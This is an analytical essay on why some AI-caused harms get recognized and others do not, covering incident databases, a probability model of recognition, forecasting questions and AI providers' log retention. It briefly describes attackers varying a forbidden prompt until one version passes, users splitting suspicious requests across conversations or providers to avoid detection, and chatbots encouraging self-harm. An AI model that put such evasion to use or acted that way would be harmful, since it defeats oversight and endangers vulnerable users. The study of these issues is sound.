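# How detecting and attributing AI involvement decides which AI disasters are recognized

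## What it takes for a harm to be recognized as caused by AI

An AI incident is, loosely, an event in which an AI system contributes to harming people, property or institutions. Several groups have compiled public catalogues of such events since 2018. Their entries range from car crashes to a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) traces the idea of cataloguing incidents to commercial aviation, where shared accident records get much of the credit for decades of rising safety. Governments, insurers and researchers often have little other data on where AI is dangerous.

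The first event the public calls an AI disaster may not come from the first domain in which AI failed disastrously, because people probably would not recognize equally grave events in every domain equally quickly. A motorway pile-up of driverless cars leaves wrecked vehicles of a known make, whereas someone infected with a virus that a criminal designed with a chatbot's help looks like any other patient. An epidemic of that virus could start a year before the pile-up and still be recorded as a natural outbreak, so the public would call the pile-up the first AI disaster.

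### Detection and attribution

Detection means noticing that a harm has happened. AI attribution means establishing that an AI system contributed to it. Actor attribution, a separate question, means establishing which person, group or state was behind it. If a company's customer records are stolen, its staff may detect the theft within a week and investigators may trace it to a known criminal group within a month, but nobody may ever learn whether the group used an AI model to write its tools. Security specialists usually mean the actor when they speak of "attribution", so a headline can report a case as solved when nobody has established whether AI was involved.

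A recognized AI harm is one that the public accepts as caused or materially aided by AI, whether or not it was. Recognized harms can therefore include cases of false attribution, which means blaming AI for a harm to which it did not materially contribute.

The claim that AI "contributed" to a harm can be weak or strong. The weakest version is that AI was merely present, as when a car's lane-keeping system was on when a lorry ran a red light and hit the car. The strongest is that AI was the sole cause, which is rare, since somebody nearly always chose to deploy the system or failed to check it. Most disputes are about material contribution, which falls between these two and means that without the AI, the harm would not have happened, or would have been markedly less likely or less severe. Presence is the easiest of the three to prove and the least informative. Once most office workers, drivers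 and criminals use AI daily, it will be present in the background of almost any harm.

### How the two main databases define and collect incidents

As of July 2025, there was no generally accepted definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). The paper's working definition covers events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have. The two best-known public databases each use a somewhat different definition.

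The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit collaborative, includes alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors a but-for test, which excludes an event if the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The system need not be the sole or dominant cause, but a mere connection to the event is not enough. For example, the guide excludes a case in which a corporate AI programme exposes employee data through ordinary faulty access controls, because the AI played no part in the leak.

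That threshold is close to material contribution, though the two can differ. A system that raises a patient's risk of dying from 20% to 30% makes death much more likely. But if the system never saves anyone, two-thirds of the patients who die would have died anyway, so a strict but-for test applied to any one of these deaths would probably exclude it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm. Including indirect harm makes this definition broader than the AIID's test. The listed harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights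 or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such a harm but did not is a "hazard".

The databases differ more in how they collect incidents than in how they define them. Volunteers send AIID reports, mostly news articles, through a web form, and human editors decide what each article shows. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors just pass on incidents they happen to read about. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the data in March 2025, a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, most had submitted one, and the heaviest submitters were current or former editors. AIID's coverage therefore depends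 a good deal on what a few people read.

The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event. The monitor takes only events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car". A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then repeat the process on the individual articles about each event, and the majority label can replace the first one. Of about 1,000 tagged events a day, some ten to thirty remain (the OECD gives both figures). The OECD does not verify the underlying reports.

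Two features of this pipeline affect which harms people see first. The pipeline applies the AI tag before anything else, so a story that does not mention AI never reaches the classifier. The monitor also gathers articles on an event for only four days. If investigators discover AI's role a year later, the article announcing it will probably enter as a new event with a new date. AIID editors instead attach later reports to the existing record and date the record by the harmful event when they can establish its date, so a late discovery can in principle appear at the right point in AIID's chronology. The monitor's chronology is closer to a record of news coverage, and OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* accordingly presents its findings as patterns of media attention across 14 themes.

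The machine-sorted method also yields far more entries. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in AIID and 9,218 in the monitor, plus 5,312 hazards. Duplicates may account for much of the difference. When the researchers searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained.

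### Uncertainty about cause

Neither database determines whether AI caused a harm. AIID records allegations, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to read an incident's title as a finding of technical causation. Richards and colleagues note that contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. The companies involved rarely confirm incidents. Since AIID began tagging official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. When later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify the record or remove it.

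More disclosure, even if mandatory, would help only up to a point. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, argues that even the developer cannot establish some facts. A customer may have modified the system, or its logs may have missed the relevant inputs or been destroyed. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, it is still unclear exactly when the algorithm entered the decision process. The but-for question is also hard to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. The paper does not conclude that cataloguing is futile. Aviation and cybersecurity investigators face similar uncertainty, and one classification scheme built on the database's data marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

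### Six places where a harm can drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, people must attribute it to AI, a record must be created and survive, the record must reach someone who will report it, the database must capture the report, and the report must fall within the database's scope.

An invented case shows how each filter works. A regional hospital in Portugal buys software that sorts chest scans by urgency. An update makes the software rank one type of lung clot too low. Over four months, the radiologists read eleven scans showing this type of clot hours late, and three patients die.

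Detection, the first filter, is already hard to pass because lung clots kill people in large hospitals every year. Each family sees only one death, so an increase becomes visible only if someone compares the death rate with that of an earlier period.

Suppose a doctor does notice that scans are being read late. The department is short of staff, which is a plausible explanation for the delays. Before she could attribute them to AI, she would have to know that a model orders the queue, and then compare that order with the order in which the scans arrived.

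To make that comparison, she needs the old queue. She can't make it if the software deletes its scores after thirty days or the vendor has since replaced the model. Mengesha and colleagues place recording after attribution, which is right for the written finding, but attribution depends on records made earlier. A missing log can stop a case at either filter.

Suppose the log exists and the hospital names the software in an internal report. The people who decide whether to disclose this have reasons to keep quiet. The hospital informs the vendor, settles confidentially with two of the families and publishes nothing.

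The third family goes to a local newspaper, which runs the story in Portuguese under a headline about hospital delays. The OECD's monitor will pick it up only if Event Registry tags an article about "sorting software" as AI. For the story to reach AIID, a contributor must read that newspaper or have keyword alerts that work in Portuguese.

Finally, an AIID editor has to decide whether the case is in scope, which means judging whether the patient would probably have died anyway. With a fast-moving clot, there may be no good way to tell. If the article reports only that deaths rose, without identifying a patient, the editor would normally file it as an "issue", AIID's category for hazards and concerns without a qualifying event. The same article might well count as an incident under the OECD's looser wording.

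A harm must pass all six filters to be recognized, so the losses at each filter multiply. If 80% of harms passed each one, only 26% would pass all six. If 50% passed each one, fewer than 2% would. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones. A fairly small disadvantage at every filter can leave a domain almost absent from the record.

Mengesha and colleagues rate inclusion as highly likely for acute, dramatic, novel and plainly AI-related harm to articulate English-speaking individuals, especially in regulated sectors. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and a fatal driverless-car collision that a regulator investigates. They consider inclusion moderately likely for harms that people can detect and record but that stall at attribution or disclosure, such as algorithmic bias that surfaces through litigation, or terrorism-related incidents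 that governments suppress for security reasons. They rate it least likely for slow, diffuse harms to marginalized or remote populations, such as when a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalizes certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone having identified the pattern.

This ranking is a judgement by people who know the databases well, not a measurement, which would be hard to make without records of the missing cases. Atherton and McGregor likewise expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented in AIID, but McGregor co-wrote both documents, so their agreement is weak corroboration. Richards and colleagues, working from outside the project, also concluded that sampling bias heavily affects AIID's statistics. Raw counts also mix how readily people report harms with how much AI is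 in use and how often its use causes harm.

### Warning shots

Recognition matters for policy as well as for statistics. People concerned with catastrophic AI risk often speak of a "warning shot". *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a forum post, defines this as an event that raises the concern of a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers. EA Forum's *Warning shot*, an encyclopedia entry, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin by making people worry about later catastrophes. It uses "warning sign" for anything that increases concern, whether or not it is a catastrophe. Both definitions depend on how people react, so an event that kills many people is not an AI warning shot if nobody connects it with AI.

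A 2026 framework lists eight conditions for an AI disaster to produce effective policy. The disaster has to be likely, and it has to happen early enough for a response to matter. It has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected, because people get used to harms that build up gradually. People have to believe AI caused it, and they have to become hostile to further AI development rather than enthusiastic about it. A workable policy also has to be ready, with advocates in position to push for it.

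The condition about cause depends only on whether people believe AI caused the harm. A blackout could meet it if the public wrongly blamed AI, but not if an AI caused the blackout and engineers attributed it to a storm. The events that matter for policy are therefore those recognized as AI harms, including those falsely attributed to AI.

Historical disasters give this condition some support. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion. The source was soon undisputed, and within five months states had negotiated two binding conventions on nuclear accidents. The origin of COVID-19 is still contested, and the pandemic treaty that followed took more than three years to negotiate. But states also had an established international agency to draft the nuclear conventions. Fukushima in 2011 received the same top severity rating as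 Chernobyl, and nobody doubted its source, but it led only to a non-binding action plan.

Which of the eight conditions fail depends on the domain. A cyberattack that cut off a city's water would be visceral, but years of smaller attacks have made it less surprising, and much of the response might be to buy AI for defence. When AI speeds up a military's targeting, its own government sees an advantage, and secrecy limits what anyone else sees. An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but attribution is the condition most likely to fail, since the pathogen might carry no sign that anyone had used a model to design it.

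## How unequal recognition changes which AI disaster appears first

People may recognize AI disasters in a different order from the one in which they happen. The size of the difference depends on how often disasters happen in each domain and how often people recognize them there. A simple probability model shows roughly how large the effect could be.

### The model

A domain's true rate, λ (lambda), is the average number of AI-caused harms per year above a chosen severity threshold, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage. We assume that these harms follow a Poisson process, meaning that one is equally likely on any day, no matter when the last one occurred. At a rate of three a year, the average wait is four months, but about one year in twenty will have no harms and about one in twenty will have exactly six. The chance that t years pass without a harm is e^(−λt), where e is roughly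 2.718.

Pooling harms from all domains into one stream lets us compare the domains. If chatbots cause one harm a year, cyberattacks three and military systems two, the stream has six a year, and one in six is a chatbot harm. The first harm is as likely as any other to be a chatbot harm, so its chance is also one in six. In general, the probability that domain i has the first real harm is λi/Σλ, its rate divided by the sum of all the domains' rates. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare derive the same result for any two independent Poisson processes.

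The recognition probability, q, is the chance that people recognize a given AI-caused harm as one. Treat recognition as a weighted coin toss, made separately for each harm. University of Iowa's *Properties of Poisson Processes* has a traffic example that works the same way: if 20 vehicles a minute reach a junction at random and 30% of them are trucks, then trucks arrive at random at six a minute. Recognized harms likewise form a random stream of their own, with rate qλ. The chance that domain i has the first recognized harm is therefore

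qiλi / Σqλ

The lecture notes also prove that the two streams produced by the coin tosses are independent. For given values of λ and q, a year with few recognized harms is therefore not evidence that there were few unrecognized ones.

### An invented example

Nobody has measured λ or q for these domains, so all the numbers here are invented.

| Domain | Real harms a year (λ) | Recognition probability (q) | Recognized harms a year (qλ) | Chance of first real harm | Chance of first recognized harm |
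|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 17% | 53% |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% | 40% |
| Military | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 33% | 7% |

Of the three, chatbots are the least likely to cause the first disaster but the most likely to cause the first recognized one. Military systems cause a third of the disasters but have only a one in fifteen chance of causing the first recognized one.

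People recognize 1.5 of the six harms a year, or one in four, so on average three harms go unrecognized before the first recognized one. The first harm comes after two months on average, and the first recognized one after eight. In 55% of cases, the first harm and the first recognized harm come from different domains. If the first recognized disaster involves a chatbot, there is a 62% chance that at least one unrecognized AI cyber disaster came before it.

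Small errors in q can also change the order. If people recognized 30% of AI cyber disasters instead of 20%, cyber would overtake chatbots, with a 50% chance of having the first recognized disaster compared with 44% for chatbots. Even a good expert estimate of q might only be accurate to within a factor of two, which isn't precise enough to tell which of the two domains is more likely to come first.

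### Delay

Recognition in the example is instant, which is unrealistic for any harm that needs an investigation. Take chatbots and cyberattacks alone, with 0.8 and 0.6 recognized harms a year. Without delay, cyber has the first recognized harm with probability 0.6/1.4, or 43%. Now suppose investigators always need a year to establish AI's part in a cyberattack, while people recognize chatbot harms at once. Cyber can come first only if the first year passes without a recognized chatbot harm, which has probability e^(−0.8), or 45%. After such a year the two domains compete on the original terms, because in a Poisson process the time already spent waiting doesn't affect the time still to come. Cyber's chance is therefore

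e^(−0.8) × 0.6/1.4 = 19%

A three-year delay would reduce cyber's chance of coming first to 4%. Real delays vary, which helps the slower domain somewhat. If the cyber delay averaged a year but followed an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few long ones, cyber's chance would be 26%, because one quickly recognized case is enough to put it first.

Growth in AI use increases the effect of delay. Suppose harms in both domains double every year from the same starting rates. Without delay, harms happen sooner, but which domain is likely to come first doesn't change. With a one-year delay, however, cyber's chance of coming first now falls to 9%, because by the time investigators have explained one year's cyberattacks, chatbots are causing harm at twice the rate they were when those attacks happened. If AI use is growing quickly, domains with slow investigations could look safe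 for longer than the length of an investigation would suggest.

If a disaster is recognized late rather than never, historians can still correct the chronology by dating it to when it happened. But by the time they put the cyberattack in its proper place, governments may have spent a year writing laws about chatbots.

### False attribution

False attribution adds further cases to the record. Let ν (nu) be the number of harms a year in a domain to which AI did not materially contribute, counting only those above the severity threshold, and f the chance that people blame AI for any one of them. The domain then produces recognized AI harms at the rate

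qλ + fν

where the first term counts the correct cases and the second the false ones.

Suppose AI causes three cyber disasters a year, and thirty others are ordinary. If people recognize 20% of the AI-caused disasters and wrongly blame AI for 1% of the ordinary ones, there are 0.6 correct cases a year and 0.3 false ones, so a third of the recognized cases are false. This can happen even if investigators are right about 99% of ordinary disasters, because those are so much more common. An accurate test for a rare disease gives many false positives for the same reason. If people blamed AI for 2% of ordinary disasters, half of the recognized cases would be false.

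Adding these false cases to the three-domain example raises cyber's recognized rate to 0.9 a year and its chance of having the first recognized disaster to 50%. That equals its chance of having the first real one, but only by coincidence. There is a one-in-six chance that the first recognized "AI disaster" would be an ordinary cyberattack.

False attribution therefore does the most damage in domains where comparable harms without AI are common and AI involvement is rare or hard to detect. In a domain where nearly every candidate case involves AI, ν is small and even careless attribution adds few false cases.

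### Do large disasters escape the problem?

Using one value of q for every harm in a domain ignores severity. A cyberattack that kills two hundred people will get a public inquiry, while one that inconveniences a shipping firm may not get a police report. If q is close to 1 for the worst events, the order in which they are recognized might roughly match the order in which they happen.

There is decent evidence that attention rises with severity. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found that coverage of foreign natural disasters by 466 news sources in 123 countries was strongly related to the number of deaths. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) found that residents of New York and Chicago reported problems such as damaged street trees to city agencies at substantially higher rates when the problems were more hazardous.

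The type of disaster matters as well as its size. Fetzer and Garg also found that coverage heavily favored earthquakes, accidents and wildfires. According to the University of Warwick, their study found that an earthquake raised the volume of news articles by 7.4%, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures brought no systematic increase. Eisensee and Strömberg's older *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, which covered about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002, found a much larger gap. As Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) summarizes it, a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on American television news. Some AI harms, like famines, are slow and have no obvious first day.

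These studies measure news coverage of events whose nature was mostly clear. For an event to be recognized as an AI disaster, someone must also establish AI's role in it. Investigators can be certain that a harm happened without settling its cause, as with the origin of COVID-19.

q is the chance that people detect a harm multiplied by the chance that, having detected it, they attribute it to AI. Suppose that in the invented example these two chances were 100% and 80% for chatbots, 50% and 40% for cyber, and 25% and 20% for the military. If disasters were so large that everybody noticed them, and were divided among the domains in the same proportions as before, detection would rise to 100% everywhere and q would be 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The chances of having the first recognized disaster would then be 33% for chatbots, 50% for cyber and 17% for the military, compared with true chances of 17%,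 50% and 33%. Perfect detection would remove about half of the error for chatbots and somewhat more than a third of it for the military. The remaining error comes from unequal attribution, so greater severity would reduce it only by improving attribution too.

Severity probably improves attribution to some extent. A court that would ignore a small loss may order a company to hand over its logs after a large one, and dozens of specialists may examine the same malware. How much this helps depends on whether anyone kept the evidence. Severity may also raise f, because after a catastrophe people want an explanation quickly and AI is an easy one to give.

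The severity threshold also affects λ. If it rises from ten deaths to ten thousand, the domains where harm comes one victim at a time will mostly drop out, leaving those where a single event can kill many people. Which event counts as "the first AI disaster" therefore depends on the threshold, since λ and q differ at each one.

### When one case changes the next

Recognizing one case makes similar cases more likely to be recognized, whereas the coin tosses in the model are independent. After one widely reported death linked to a chatbot, bereaved families look through old conversations, lawyers advertise for clients, and reporters who once ignored such stories start to search for them.

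This happens after the first disaster is recognized, so it affects which one is recognized second. In the invented example, suppose the first recognized disaster is a cyberattack and the publicity doubles q for cyber to 0.4. The chance that the next recognized disaster is also a cyberattack then rises from 40% to 57%. A run of recognized cyber disasters would look like a worsening threat even if λ had stayed the same.

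Feedback can also start before the first disaster. Harms below the severity threshold come earlier and in greater numbers, and people learn from them what to look for. A domain with many small, visible failures may therefore have a high q by the time it produces a large one. Publicity about the small failures may also raise f, as people begin to attribute ordinary harms to AI.

Attention can also fall. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, public interest in AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, but individual incidents may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. Unrelated news can crowd out coverage too, which is how Eisensee and Strömberg explain their finding that American disaster relief depended partly on whether a disaster coincided with events such as the Olympic Games. An AI disaster in the week of a presidential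 election might have a much lower q than the same disaster a month later.

The harms themselves may not be independent either. If dozens of hospitals use the same model, one faulty update could harm patients in all of them on the same day. Counting each cluster of harms as one event largely solves this problem, and the MIT lecture notes treat arrivals in pairs the same way.

The model works best for harms like crashes, attacks and outbreaks, which can be dated, and it fits slow harms less well. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report. Such harms don't begin on a specific date, so it makes little sense to ask whether they came first.

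### What nobody can learn from the record alone

A list of recognized harms can be used to estimate how often harms are recognized, but not how often they occur. Even without false attribution, the list gives an estimate only of qλ, the probability of recognition times the rate of real disasters. A domain with 0.6 recognized disasters a year might have 0.6 real ones that are all recognized, six with a 10% chance of recognition, or sixty with a 1% chance. Lists from all three would look alike, and a longer list would only make the estimate of qλ more precise. With false attribution, λ could even be zero.

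*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) shows that in a standard model of under-reported counts, a high observed count can come from either a high underlying rate or a high reporting rate. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which models tuberculosis cases, concludes that separating the two takes information from outside the counts. It adds that the method can't determine by itself whether a given factor affects the number of cases or the reporting of them. Similarly, if recognized AI harms were concentrated in rich countries, that could be because those countries use more AI or because they have more journalists.

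Liu and colleagues faced the same difficulty with reports of fallen trees. A neighbourhood that sends in few reports may have healthy trees or residents who don't call. The researchers proved that these two explanations can't be told apart if one ignores repeat reports of the same incident, then used the repeats to separate them. They found that some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. AI harms may need other methods, but the study shows that outsiders can sometimes recover q when the data contain more than a count.

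Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. OpenAI's products might fail unusually often, but the count could also be high because they have an enormous number of users and because incident databases over-represent prominent companies.

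Trends within one domain are more informative. If q, the share of real harms that are recognized, stays the same and false cases are few, then when recognized harms double, real harms have doubled too, whatever the value of q. Mengesha and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that comparisons over time are more robust than absolute counts, because stable biases cancel out. But q may not stay the same, since a burst of publicity can change it within weeks.

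Even if we knew λ, we wouldn't know how dangerous a system is to use, because λ also depends on exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated that Americans seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates rely heavily on extending OpenAI's own figures to other companies.

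### Forecasts that resolve on recognition

Many public forecasts about AI disasters are forecasts of recognized ones, because the rule for deciding a forecasting question's answer usually refers to what governments or news organizations have reported.

The clearest example is *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a question posted on the forecasting site Metaculus in May 2023 about whether people would "widely" attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. According to its background text, reproduced on the play-money prediction market Manifold, nobody had yet directly attributed an infrastructure cyberattack to AI. The forecasters gave the event a 1% chance, and the question resolved No in January 2025. Taken literally, the question would have resolved No if everyone had blamed an AI attack on ordinary criminals, and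 Yes if everyone had blamed an ordinary attack on AI.

A No is stronger evidence of safety when q is higher. Suppose a forecaster thinks a period is equally likely to contain one AI-caused disaster or none. If people recognize 80% of such disasters, hearing of none should lower the forecaster's estimate that one happened from 50% to 17%. If they recognize 20%, the estimate should fall only to 44%. A No is therefore weak evidence of safety in domains where recognition is poor. A billion-dollar infrastructure failure is hard to miss, so the main doubt on that question is whether anyone would have found AI's part in it.

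RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), a more recent question with similar wording, concerned critical infrastructure in G20 countries and ran from December 2025 to July 2026. It required AI to have played a substantial part, but credible reporting that called the attack "AI-enabled" or "AI-powered" was enough to establish this. A government, a large security company or a similar body also had to link the attack to a state. If AI attribution and actor attribution each had an independent 50% chance of happening within the window of about six months, three-quarters of the attacks that really met the description would have counted as No. The final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved No.

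Some questions with this kind of wording are still open. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* requires an official report or a major news story that names a deployed AI system as a primary cause. In February 2026 it stood at 73%, though with only six traders. If that were a sound forecast of recognized disasters, the forecast for real ones should be higher. For example, if people recognized only half of such disasters, real ones would be twice as frequent. The chance of having none would then be 0.27 squared, or 7%, which leaves a 93% chance of at least one. False attribution would lower that estimate. So would the question creator's ruling that deaths from a self-driving fleet can add up to the thousand over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers, because the question could then resolve Yes without any single disaster.

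Deadlines can also exclude incidents that are recognized late. Manifold's question *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers damage of more than $100 million in 2026 and requires public documentation by 31 December 2026. An incident that happens in November 2026 but comes to light the following January would not count. The longer recognition takes, the earlier in the year an incident must happen to count.

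Other questions ask whether something happened, not whether anyone attributed it to AI or blamed AI for it. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether an attack making important use of large language models would "occur" before 2025. It resolved No on 31 December 2024, the day it closed, which left no time for later discoveries. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, copied from a list by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, asks whether an AI system was the primary cause, in the sense of who is legally or morally at fault. But whoever resolves it can judge only harms that have come to light.

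Stricter definitions of cause can make AI disasters even harder to recognize. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, which compares forecasting questions, describes two on Metaculus about AI malfunctions before 2032. Both require the system to have behaved unexpectedly and exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI. Forecasters have given an 80% chance to a malfunction that kills at least 100 people or costs $1 billion, and 40% to one that kills 1,000 or costs $200 billion. For either question to resolve Yes, somebody must show that AI was involved, find out why it failed, and rule out negligence by the people running it, who would often hold the evidence.

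In Manifold's market *If an AI system is responsible for the deaths*, traders bet on which company would be most to blame if AI killed at least 5,000 Americans by the end of 2027. If there are several such events, the market resolves to the company responsible for the first. The creator decides who is responsible and has said that academic studies or investigative journalism could establish a cumulative toll. Traders therefore have to consider both which company is most likely to cause such a disaster and which company's disaster the creator would hear about first.

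## Records of AI use: what is kept, who holds it and who must report

To establish that an AI system contributed to a harm, investigators need to know what instructions the system received and what it did in response. For most systems, only the company that runs the model or the organization that uses it has this information, and they often delete it within a month.

### Logs and transcripts

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can log every prompt and answer. The log can show that a particular account asked for a piece of malware on 3 March and received it, but not that the customer then used the malware or that he couldn't have written it himself. A provider's log is therefore strong evidence that AI was present and weaker evidence that it contributed materially.

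Providers delete most of these logs quickly. OpenAI keeps prompts and responses sent through its API, the interface that businesses use to build its models into their own products, for up to 30 days by default. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company has the same 30-day period for its API, but keeps chats that its automated classifiers flag as breaking its usage policy for up to two years. Anthropic therefore tends to lose the dangerous conversations that its classifiers miss, which are also the ones investigators are least likely to have another lead on.

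A 30-day retention period is short compared with most investigations. If investigators asked for a log 90 days after the conversation on average, and the delay followed an exponential distribution, only 28% of their requests would arrive before the provider deleted the log.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or answers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic diverged on whether to offer these contracts for their most capable models. Since 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has kept all prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days. It does so because some attacks become visible only across many requests, as may happen when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety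 system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which automated software looks for patterns across a customer's requests. The content stays on servers the customer controls or under encryption keys that only the customer has. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns only its category and severity, unless the customer chooses to share the content.

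This may work well for stopping misuse, but it is less useful for reconstructing a harm afterwards, because the customer holds the evidence and may be the wrongdoer. OpenAI's terms let it withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate severe risks, and then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. But it must first notify the customer in writing, and it can't recover conversations it never stored.

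Even a complete log can be misleading if a user splits the work across conversations. OpenAI's head of product policy gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each conversation might look like ordinary research. A provider can connect the two if they come from the same account, and perhaps if they come from different accounts. If the user takes the second question to a competitor, each provider has a record of only one conversation.

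The organization that deploys an AI system, such as a bank with a customer-service agent, may keep its own logs. These can record things the provider never sees, including which employee approved an action and what happened to the customer's account afterwards. How long they last depends largely on the deployer. OpenAI keeps compliance logs for its enterprise customers for 30 days, so a customer who wants them for longer has to keep downloading them. Anthropic keeps its enterprise customers' data indefinitely by default, but a customer can set a shorter period. As soon as the customer saves that change, Anthropic schedules all data older than the new limit for permanent deletion.

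According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions run on employees' computers, in apps such as its coding agent Claude Code, for six years by default. It doesn't capture sessions under zero retention, so the only copy of those may be on the employee's laptop.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the only record of its use may be on the user's machine. The owner can wipe that machine, and investigators may never learn whose machine to look for. Investigators sometimes get lucky. The developer of the malware VoidLink left planning files exposed, and these showed that AI had written most of it.

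### Evidence from output and behaviour

Without a log, investigators have to work from the AI's text, code or actions. The most reliable trace would be a watermark, a hidden pattern that the model adds as it generates its output. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described a way of tracing their models' output or use downstream, and NVIDIA's method was a watermark.

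EU law now requires providers of generative AI to mark their output. A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act gave systems already on the market before 2 August four more months to comply, a period that ended on 2 December. The marks should help identify AI output from careless users, but a careful user can rewrite the text or use an open-weight model that adds no mark. Marking therefore probably helps attribution least in deliberate crimes.

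Without a watermark, a detector must rely on style alone. In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. OpenAI withdrew it six months later. Detectors have since improved a lot. In 2025, University of Chicago researchers found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long passages and did slightly worse on short ones.

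Such results for long, unedited passages are less useful to an investigator than they sound. The evidence in a criminal case may be a two-line phishing email or an edited text, and the results don't carry over to either. Code is probably harder still, because programmers copy standard solutions from one another and formatting tools remove much of their personal style.

As with false attribution in general, false positives matter most where AI text is rare. A detector might catch 95% of AI text and wrongly flag 1% of human text. About half of its flags would be wrong if one in a hundred documents were AI-written, compared with only about one in a hundred if half were. But where half the documents are AI-written, even a correct flag would be weak evidence of whether AI made a difference to the harm.

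The speed and pattern of actions can also suggest AI. A victim's servers may record an intruder trying hundreds of commands a minute, which rules out a person typing but not an ordinary script. Quick adaptation is better evidence. A simple script repeats a failed command, whereas an AI agent may read the error message and try something different two seconds later. But a good programmer can write a script that handles common errors, and an agent told to work slowly may pass for a person. The victim holds this evidence unless the intruder deletes it.

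Finally, someone may admit that AI was involved. A user may confess, an employee may talk to a reporter, or a provider may announce that it caught someone misusing its model. Admissions can supply facts that no log contains, such as whether the user had already tried and failed without AI. But they are selective, since providers can announce only the misuse they found. A defendant may also exaggerate a chatbot's influence to seem less culpable.

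### What an investigator needs

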